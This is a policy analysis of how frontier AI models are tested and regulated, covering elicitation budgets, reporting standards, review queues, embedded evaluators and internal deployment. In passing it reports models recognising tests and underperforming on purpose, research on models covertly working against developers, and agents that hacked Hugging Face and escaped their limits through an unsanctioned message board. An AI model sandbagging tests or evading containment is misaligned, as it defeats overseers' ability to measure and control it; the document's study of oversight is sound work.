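This fits an earlier experiment on GPT-4. METR (2024) gave several versions of the model 195 tasks. The raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, succeeded at about 5%. OpenAI's further training raised this to 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools and had the model generate eight possible actions at each step, with a second model choosing between them. This raised the score to 38%, but the gain over 30% was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement over the raw model had therefore come from OpenAI's training. But two popular open-source scaffolds (the prompts and tools built around a model) did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a careless tester can easily make a model look weaker than it is.

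These results do not contradict AISI's, because METR mainly changed the scaffold, AISI mainly changed the budget, and their tasks differed. AISI cites METR's work as a sign that larger budgets may not help with all software engineering. Some METR staff also expect large gains elsewhere. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, by joelbkr, describes a set of machine-learning research tasks on which he and his colleagues expected scores to level off as the models made more attempts, but they never did. On another benchmark, agents had ten hours for each task, but several models stopped after two to four. According to the post, nobody at METR yet knows where the limits are.

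A test can also understate a model's ability if the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### Do published reports show how hard the testers tried?

To judge a test that finds no danger, readers need to know the model version, the safeguards that were on, the prompts and tools, the number of attempts and the token limit. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned such requirements into a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, including three on elicitation. It also asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion.

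Two months later, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports with the standard. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. None of the reports fully described its elicitation, gave an example question or specified what evidence would have led to a different conclusion.

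Some omissions significantly limited what readers could learn. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer. When the test's creators asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest. The human scores on one test came from a harder version, so that comparison is imperfect.

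The three reports came out before the standard existed, so their developers could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time. But other companies disclosed less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that one developer mentioned expert tests for chemical, biological, nuclear and similar risks without giving any numbers.

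A larger review, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem persists. It collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or the maximum output length. Where developers and outsiders had reported on the same thing, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the details and developers supplied none.

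These figures show how little a reader can check, although they cover all kinds of benchmark, most of them unrelated to danger, and a missing setting does not prove that the tester used a bad one. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a result from only one party. Among groups of results from more than one organisation, 51.9% had scores that differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. A file that contains a single score from a single tester should therefore carry less weight than the precision of the score suggests.

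Secrecy has some justification, because a detailed account of how testers got dangerous help from a model could teach an attacker to do the same. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes publishing the main findings and the limits of the study but sharing detailed methods only within trusted networks. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer show sensitive details to an independent party, which would then confirm publicly that it had seen them.

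Neither reason applies to most of the basic facts. An attacker learns little from the number of attempts or a token limit, and AISI asks evaluators to disclose such limits. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), similarly asks them to document their metrics, datasets and protocols. An evidence condition could settle much of the dispute by requiring the basic facts to be published and the full method to be filed confidentially. Signatories of the EU's code already do roughly this when they send unredacted reports to the AI Office.

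### How large should a safety margin be?

METR proposed in 2024 that evaluators add a safety margin to their results, because the developer might improve the model before the next test and outsiders might also improve it, particularly anyone who stole it. A model that came close to a danger threshold would then count as having crossed it.

Choosing a single margin is hard. Ten percentage points would have covered METR's own improvements to GPT-4, but would be far too small in AISI's illustrative case, where a model succeeds at 5% of hacking tasks with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million. On HealthBench, extra tokens added less than one percentage point.

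A margin based on the model's own results would be more defensible. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token limit added roughly the same amount to the success rate. Suppose a model scores 20% with 5 million tokens and 25% with 10 million. Three more doublings, to 80 million tokens, would bring it to about 40%, and the evaluators could compare that figure with the threshold. The projection may be wrong if the curve flattens or steepens, and AISI is still working on reliable ways to predict the results of runs with high token limits from runs with low ones. Even so, a projection gives the developer and the regulator a specific estimate to debate.

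When a model solves nearly every task in a test, the test has not measured the limit of its ability, so adding a margin of, say, ten points to its score cannot establish that limit. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because its test set has too few tasks that long.

### A minimum level of effort

A developer has a commercial reason not to test its model too thoroughly, because better elicitation can only make the model look more dangerous. If a law sets requirements based only on the score, a company that tests halfheartedly has an advantage over one that tests well. This is a milder form of the incentive to stay ignorant that Wagner described in the chemical industry. Requiring a minimum level of testing effort would reduce this incentive.

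The law could require what AISI calls a "minimum informative budget", which should last longer than a fixed minimum number of tokens or attempts, since a fixed number would soon be out of date. Evaluators raise the limit until doing so no longer helps the model solve harder tasks, and only then treat a failure as informative. They could stop almost immediately on a benchmark like HealthBench but would have to go much further on hacking tasks. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, all ten models that tried AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

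The computing cost is modest for a large developer. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks has 71 tasks, so running each one five times at the average price would cost about $3,550. Running each one 299 times would cost about $212,000 and give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success on a task that the model completes 1% of the time. Studies with human experts cost more and take longer, so a rule could require many more attempts in automated tests than in tests with people.

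A curve can also level off because the testers made a mistake. The scaffold may lose track of earlier work, for example, or cut the model off after a fixed number of steps. A minimum effort therefore has to cover methods as well as quantity. Under AISI's protocol, researchers look for obvious failures and fix them, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. The protocol also matches the methods to the people who might misuse the model, because a lone amateur can't afford or operate what a government can. For an open-weight model, the methods should always include fine-tuning, which anyone with the weights can do.

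Officials would still have to judge whether the testers were competent. AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and a company could complete every item on a checklist without much skill or enthusiasm.

### Would outside evaluators find more?

A second tester helps most when it uses different methods from the first. In the earlier calculation, a test that detects 70% of dangerous models leaves a 12% chance of danger after a clean result. If a second test has the same error rates but its errors are independent of the first test's, two clean results lower that chance to about 4%. If the second tester repeats the first one's methods and misses exactly the same models, the chance stays at 12%.

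Outside evaluators often lack the access to do anything different. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that most can only send the model questions and read its answers, and that they often get days instead of weeks to test it. AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's standard measurement takes at least one to two weeks, partly because equipment breaks down and staff have to check whether the model cheated.

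Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. The lowest, which they suggest for a minor update, lets evaluators question the model but gives them little information about it. The middle level, for a significant jump in capability, adds substantial information and a limited view of the model's internal workings. At the highest level, evaluators can examine the internals fully and fine-tune the model. They would use this level for the largest jumps, or when the decision to release depends on the evaluation. Under an approval rule, that decision would always depend on the evaluation.

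Giving evaluators more access creates risks. An evaluator with an unrestricted model could misuse it, and one that works for several developers might leak one developer's trade secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure rooms. They also point to tools that let an evaluator study a model without receiving a copy, though some of these are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use.

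Information from a developer can help evaluators as much as access does. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in 2025, OpenAI answered a list of questions about the model and the conditions of the test. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. METR also judged it unlikely that GPT-5 was underperforming on purpose. But it had to take OpenAI's answers largely on trust. A law could reduce this reliance on trust by penalising false answers.

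A separate problem is whether evaluators are independent of developers. METR disclosed at the top of its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because it drew on sensitive information. METR was still frank about its uncertainty, estimating the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has published its own reports on pre-release assessments, including one on GPT-5.5. A regulator should receive the evaluator's findings directly, before the developer can edit them.

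### Evidence with an expiry date

A test that found no danger becomes less reliable over time, even if nobody changes the model. Users find better prompts, programmers write better scaffolds, and computing gets cheaper. Suppose an attacker can afford 50 million tokens when a model comes out, and the price of a token halves every year. Three years later, the same money buys 400 million. If each doubling adds five points to the success rate, as in the example above, the rate will have risen by 15 points.

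A law could therefore make each result expire after a set period, when the developer would have to test again with current methods. Some events should make a result expire early, such as the discovery of a technique that gets much better performance from similar models. The period should depend on the kind of test. Results on hacking, where the gap between the ability a test finds and the ability a model has is large and changes quickly, should expire sooner than results on a subject where extra effort has repeatedly made no difference.

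Letting a test result expire works for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can respond to a bad second result by tightening filters or suspending the model. This is no use once the weights are public, so the developer of an open-weight model would have to account from the start for whatever people might get it to do over its whole useful life. That requires a larger margin and more thorough fine-tuning before release than the same model would need if it stayed on the developer's servers.

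## Can evaluation keep pace with new and updated models?

If every new model needs fresh evidence, a regulator's workload depends on how often developers release models, which they did often in 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, which Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, counted as the company's fourth model in seven weeks.

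Evaluators have often had to work in whatever time was left before a launch. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* describes METR's 2025 complaint about its short time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. METR expected that the models would have scored higher with more effort on its part. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

Testers can gain time by starting on an unfinished model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of o3 had received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final launch candidates. But a checkpoint may behave differently from the finished model, so testers have to repeat at least some of the work on the final version.

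METR's standard measurement takes one to two weeks, and the EU's code suggests at least 20 business days of testing for most risks. The laboratory trial with novices ran for eight weeks, and Google has released four models in less time than that.

### How many reviews at once?

By Little's law, the average number of reviews under way equals the rate at which models arrive multiplied by the average length of a review. US officials considered review lengths of 30 and 90 days for the June executive order. A developer releasing four models in seven weeks, or about 0.082 a day, would on average have about 2.4 models under review if each review took 30 days, and about 7.3 if it took 90.

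Google's pace that autumn may have been unusually fast. Anthropic took 153 days to go from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, or one new version every 11 weeks. The table compares the two rates and excludes Anthropic's smaller models.

| Pace of release | One developer, 30-day review | One developer, 90-day review | Five developers, 30-day review | Five developers, 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, autumn 2026 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 12 | 37 |
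| Anthropic's Fable models, June to November 2026 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2 | 6 |

A well-staffed agency could handle most of these workloads. Thirty-seven long reviews at once would be very hard, because few people are qualified to do them.

With enough reviewers, a 90-day review delays each model by 90 days but does not make releases less frequent. Serious delays begin when models arrive faster than reviewers can evaluate them. Suppose a developer submits 30 models a year to an office that can run two 30-day reviews at a time, or about 24 a year. The office is less than a fifth short of the capacity it needs, but after a year five or six models are waiting, and a new one has to wait almost three months before its review starts.

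### Which changes make old evidence stale?

Developers also change models that are already on sale. The table shows which part of the evidence each kind of change undermines.

| Change | Why old results may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The model may gain abilities, behave differently or refuse less | Capability, behaviour and safeguards |
| New tools | The model can act where it could previously only advise | Capability and behaviour with the tools, and filters on what passes through them |
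| Longer reasoning | The model may finish tasks that it used to abandon | Capability, especially on long tasks |
| Weaker safeguards | Requests that used to fail may succeed | Safeguards |
| Wider access | More people, and less trustworthy ones, can use the model | Account checks and safeguards, plus the overall judgement of risk |

Wider access is the easiest change to overlook because it does not change any capability score. Suppose one user in 100,000 would try to use a model for a serious attack. A group of 500 users would have about a 0.5% chance of including even one such person, while a group of 100 million would include about 1,000. Evidence that justified releasing a model to the small group may therefore be far too weak to justify releasing it to the public.

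### Triggers, and how to stay below them

A law has to specify which changes require a new evaluation. The simplest trigger is a new product name, but a company could avoid it by keeping the old name. Another is the developer's judgment that a change is significant. Both the EU's code and Anthropic's proposed law rely on this to some extent. It works well when the developer is honest, since the developer knows its model best, but a developer in a hurry can easily persuade itself that a change is minor.

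Training compute is easier to measure, but fine-tuning uses so little that a developer could typically fine-tune a model ten times without reaching a trigger set at 10% of the original compute. The fine-tuned model might still be far more capable than the original.

A trigger based on test scores is closer to the concern, but a developer can avoid it by splitting a large improvement into small ones. Suppose a gain of five percentage points on a hacking test requires a new evaluation. A developer that releases four updates, each adding four points, never reaches the trigger, although the model has gained 16 points. The law can prevent this by defining the gain relative to the last fully evaluated version instead of the previous update. The second update is then eight points above that version and triggers a new evaluation.

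The comparison works only if the developer runs both tests with the same tools and token limit, and if the old version's score left room for improvement.

A fixed date is the hardest trigger to avoid. If a developer must submit new evidence every six months, it can't delay the deadline by splitting a large update into smaller ones. But it could release a much stronger model the day after filing and have almost six months before the next report, so a fixed date works best as a backstop to a test based on cumulative changes.

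Developers plan in advance when to loosen a model's safeguards or open it to new users, so the law could require new evidence before either step. Small updates are often routine fixes rather than attempts to avoid the law. A running log of changes, open to the regulator, would help officials tell ordinary maintenance from a major upgrade split into small updates.

### CAISI's capacity

CAISI, the US testing centre that the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), already has some experience of reviewing frontier models. In May 2026 NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, announced arrangements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier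 AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had never been able to use. That total does not measure the length or thoroughness of each evaluation.

CAISI has very little money for such work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Sexton puts it at $15 million. If three developers kept up Google's autumn pace for a year, they would release about 90 models. A $10 million budget would provide about $110,000 per model, including salaries. Running each of AISI's 71 shorter hacking tasks 299 times would cost nearly twice that in computing alone.

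Sexton recommends $100 million a year, which would allow about $1.1 million per model. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, also called for $100 million a year, as did the original draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

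CAISI also has trouble keeping its leaders. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. CAISI is so small that it would lose considerable expertise, unless the three keep doing the same work there.

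Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more influence and money. CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations, and Congress began asking why in August. Until it resumes publishing, outsiders can't tell how good its reviews are or whether they are keeping up with releases.

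### If the reviewer is late

A law that lets a release go ahead when the reviewer misses a deadline, as OpenAI proposes, will sometimes expose the public to a dangerous model, but a law that makes the developer wait will sometimes keep a safe model from people who would benefit from it.

To compare these errors, suppose that the model in the earlier example would earn its $100 million evenly over a year, after which a newer model would replace it. If the review is a month late and the developer has to wait, it loses about $8 million. If it may release the model, the public uses an unreviewed model for a month. A defect that would do $2 billion of harm over the year would do about $167 million in that month, provided that the reviewer then finds it and the developer withdraws the model. On these figures, waiting costs less if the chance of a defect is above 5%.

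Withdrawing an open-weight model does little good, so the whole $2 billion is at stake. Waiting is then cheaper if the chance of a defect is above roughly 0.4%.

These figures count only the developer's earnings as the model's benefit. If its value to everyone were five times those earnings, the break-even points would rise to about 25% for the hosted model and 2% for the open-weight one. But an attacker might do most of the damage in the first week, which would make release riskier. Either way, the case for waiting is much stronger when the weights will be public.

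The default also affects behavior before the deadline. If a model can be released when the reviewer misses the deadline, a developer gains by answering the reviewer's questions slowly or by submitting several models at once. The law could pause the deadline while the reviewer waits for answers, but that would not help when many models arrive at once. Congress might also underfund the reviewer for years without visible consequences, because models would keep coming out on time.

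If a model must wait for release when its review is late, developers and their customers will complain loudly, which may persuade Congress to pay for more staff. But reviewers would get more blame for clearing a dangerous model than for delaying a safe one, so they would have reason to be slow. An official who disliked a company could also block its model by doing nothing, without giving reasons that a court could examine.

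The law could set different defaults for different kinds of models. When a review of a hosted model runs late, the developer could be allowed to release it to a limited number of users, while an open-weight model would have to wait. Even then, *Freedman* suggests that American courts would want a final date by which officials must justify the delay to a judge.

### Evidence that covers more than one release

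Regulators could also reduce the queue by accepting evidence that covers several models, as the EU's code does for similar models. This works less well when each model in a family is stronger than the last. In October, Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points higher than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, on Artificial Analysis's index, so evidence about Argon could not safely have replaced tests of Carbon.

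Another option is to assess companies at regular intervals, whatever they release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might pursue aims of their own. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers). If each company were assessed twice a year, evaluators would conduct eight reviews for the four companies, however many models they released.

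Periodic assessments are often out of date by the time they appear. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on 5 November but covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 between those dates and Fable 5.2 four days after the review. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning, which would have been more useful for Anthropic to hear in July.

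Evidence can also improve with time, as an earlier review shows. METR (2026) wrote in May that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's February risk report if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. Among other faults, the report relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research, because more evidence had appeared since the model's release. This included METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. A reviewer deciding before release would not have had this evidence and might reasonably have held back a model that turned out to be safe.

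Staged access, as in the June executive order, lets part of the evaluation continue while a limited group uses the model. This makes each review less urgent, though it doesn't reduce the number of reviews. Staged access is better at revealing accidents than misuse, because the first users are people the developer or the government trusts, and they are unlikely to use the model as a criminal would.

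The choice of those users can also be arbitrary. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists notes that the order sets no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the test for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it. The federation would bring in government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors because they don't depend on developers for money. It admits that this would take more time and resources, but thinks that is manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff.

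### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can start long before a model is finished and apply what they learn to the next one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems that arose much earlier in development, such as the intrusion into Hugging Face. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Testers who only send questions to the model and read its answers cannot find that out.

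Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which described the METR team's access as "employee-like". The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic gave them company equipment and workspace. METR publishes its own conclusions, but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

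The first results show how much redaction can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents METR's main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason, perhaps especially for people who worry about the speed of AI development, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, so readers at least know how much is missing.

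Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR is too small and too close to the company for the role, and that Anthropic could end its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, though its critical review in May is some evidence that these ties don't prevent it from finding fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Gyges is right that supervisors have legal powers METR lacks.

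OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Their work and their rights differ considerably.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
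| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and how well its monitoring works | Its own findings, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Its own report, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

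Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months. They cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project beginning in early December. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. It will send an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

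In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports critics' complaints that the company fell short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that only two of the four assessors seemed free to speak to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily, but agreed that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

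These projects are also slow compared with the release schedule. Transluce's staff will finish their six weeks in January, and Apollo's team will finish its four months in 2027. OpenAI may well have released another model by then. The published terms do not require OpenAI to wait for either report before releasing a model, and they do not give any assessor a say in that decision.

A legislature could make such evaluators much more useful without changing their daily work. It could guarantee their access, so that a company could not end it after an unwelcome finding, and require them to send their unredacted findings to both the company and a public authority. The authority would then have independent evidence about a model before its developer was ready to release it. Placing six evaluators at each of five companies would take 30 people, fewer than the EU AI Office already has in its evaluation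 unit. A company that released models as often as Google did in the autumn would probably need a larger team.

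## What would a condition on market release miss, and whom would it burden?

OpenAI was still testing the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July, and they escaped their limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. A law that required evidence only before a sale would not have helped, because the agents were not on sale. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked Britain's AI minister in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough.

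REACH has less of this problem because it covers manufacture as well as sale. One of its categories, the "on-site isolated intermediate", resembles a model used only to build the next model. It is a substance that a company makes and uses up on the same site to produce something else. Under Article 17, the company must still register the substance, but needs to submit only the data it can provide without new tests, as long as it rigorously contains the substance throughout its life. An AI law could similarly require less evidence for a model that stays inside the company. The company would have to show that it can contain the model, which may be getting harder.

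### Models that never reach the market

Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*. The report draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. People at both companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

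These sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more likely than others to talk to a reporter. But part of the gap is publicly known, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The companies also did not dismiss the concern in their replies to Mills. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

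A strict condition on release could lead developers to do more with their models internally. A developer that expects a long review, or a refusal, can still use its model to write code, run experiments and train a successor, which may be worth more to it than selling access. It could also sell what the model produces. Mills reports that some people envision companies keeping their strongest models to themselves and letting outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics.

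The EU's AI Act deals with part of this. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a product for sale, but not if the developer uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model behind a commercial drug-design service would be covered. A model that only does AI research for its developer probably would not be, and it is unclear whether a model that writes the code for the developer's products would be.

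SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code all require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them, as Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. In California, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. None of the three requires a developer to get an official's permission before its own staff use a model. The EU code's full Model Report is due at release, so a model that stays internal may never have one.

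OpenAI's plan, Third Way's plan and the June executive order all tie testing to the model's release to outsiders. The FRONTIER Act would go further by having IVOs judge the largest companies' precautions for internal deployment.

Revenue thresholds can create another gap. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a lab with billions from investors but nothing to sell would escape most of them. Anthropic's proposal avoids this by also counting research spending.

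### An earlier trigger

The obvious remedy is to require evidence before a developer uses a model internally or trains one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends that developers extend their safety policies to internal deployment and test a model for scheming, in which it covertly pursues its own aims, before using it. It suggests that governments could offer energy and better security in exchange for information about internal models. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a risk report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Such a report would have covered the period of at least six weeks when Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally before announcing it.

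*Why we should regulate AI before development*, an early essay by David Janků for the Centre for Future Generations, argues that governments should define which systems are too risky to build and demand safety guarantees before development begins. It points out that a thief could steal a dangerous model even if its developer had decided never to release it, and that Meta lost control of its LLaMA model when the weights leaked.

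The difficulty is that an earlier trigger leaves less to test.

| When evidence is due | What the developer could show | What the rule would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Security plans, capability forecasts and results from the previous model | Abilities that nobody forecast |
| Before internal use | Early tests of the model itself | Accidents during those tests |
| Before release | Full tests of the finished model and its safeguards | Theft, accidents and misuse inside the company |

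"Internal use" also needs a definition, since engineers start trying out a model while it is still in training. A workable definition might count internal use from the first time a model can act on the company's real systems or reach the internet. The Hugging Face example shows that testing can be dangerous, so a duty to contain the model would have to start before the first serious test. A developer could meet that duty with evidence about its computers and monitoring, which it can collect before the model exists.

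Some developers already accept that a model can need safeguards whether or not it will be released. In the Future of Life Institute's company survey, *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), OpenAI said it would require extra safeguards during development for any model that had reached its "Critical" capability level or that it forecast would reach it, regardless of release plans. Under OpenAI's policy, as under most companies' policies, the company itself decides when a model has reached that level.

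### Weights that anyone can copy

Open-weight models pose a different problem for a release condition, because nobody can recall published weights or stop users from removing the safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations cites research in which removing safeguards could cost as little as $200. National borders don't contain the weights either, since a copy on a laptop in another country works as well as the original.

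This might matter less if open models were far behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis to estimate the gap on 3 December. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months in hacking. The two estimates use different tests, and neither includes the stronger models that American companies have not released.

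A three-month gap is about as long as a 90-day review. If American developers had to wait 90 days and Chinese developers did not, the best open-weight model could be about as capable as a new American model by the time the American model came out. The effect would be smaller if Chinese developers depend on public American models, for example by training on those models' outputs, because a delay would then slow Chinese developers too.

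Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability. At the estimated gap of six or seven months for hacking, people could download something comparable by October or November. The restriction gave defenders that much time to repair their systems, which is valuable, but it did not permanently keep the ability from attackers.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also warns that Chinese open-weight models are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. It notes that most of the leading models, open and closed, come from American and Chinese companies beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A British rule could bind a Chinese company that sells a service in Britain, but it would be hard to enforce against one that only posts model weights on a website in China.

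### Hosts, deployers and government buyers

A government that cannot regulate a model's developer may be able to regulate the companies that use the model. American companies are adopting Chinese models because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customise, according to a report of 20 November by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among its examples. These examples show that well-known companies use Chinese models, but not how common the practice is.

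The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models. They warn that removing Chinese models later would take years. By Raschka's estimates, a company that switched from the best Chinese open model to the best American one would lose about three months of progress, a loss many companies could tolerate.

A purchasing ban is easy to enforce because the government controls its own contracts. But a ban based on nationality, like June's export controls, applies regardless of whether a model is safe. OpenAI's proposal to require a recognised evaluation for sensitive government work makes more sense as a safety rule because it would exclude any untested model, American or Chinese.

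The law could also place duties on hosts (the cloud companies and websites that run models or distribute their weights) and on deployers (the companies that build products with the models). A cloud company might have to obtain evaluation evidence before offering a frontier model to customers. EU guidelines already do something similar when a developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's distribution. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU market, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider.

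A condition on market release may fall on a company that can't meet it. A travel website can test whether a chatbot gives correct refund advice, but it can't hire virologists for an eight-week laboratory trial. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) says that developers are already too free to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to prevent harm. The committee thinks responsibility should fall on whoever can best prevent the harm.

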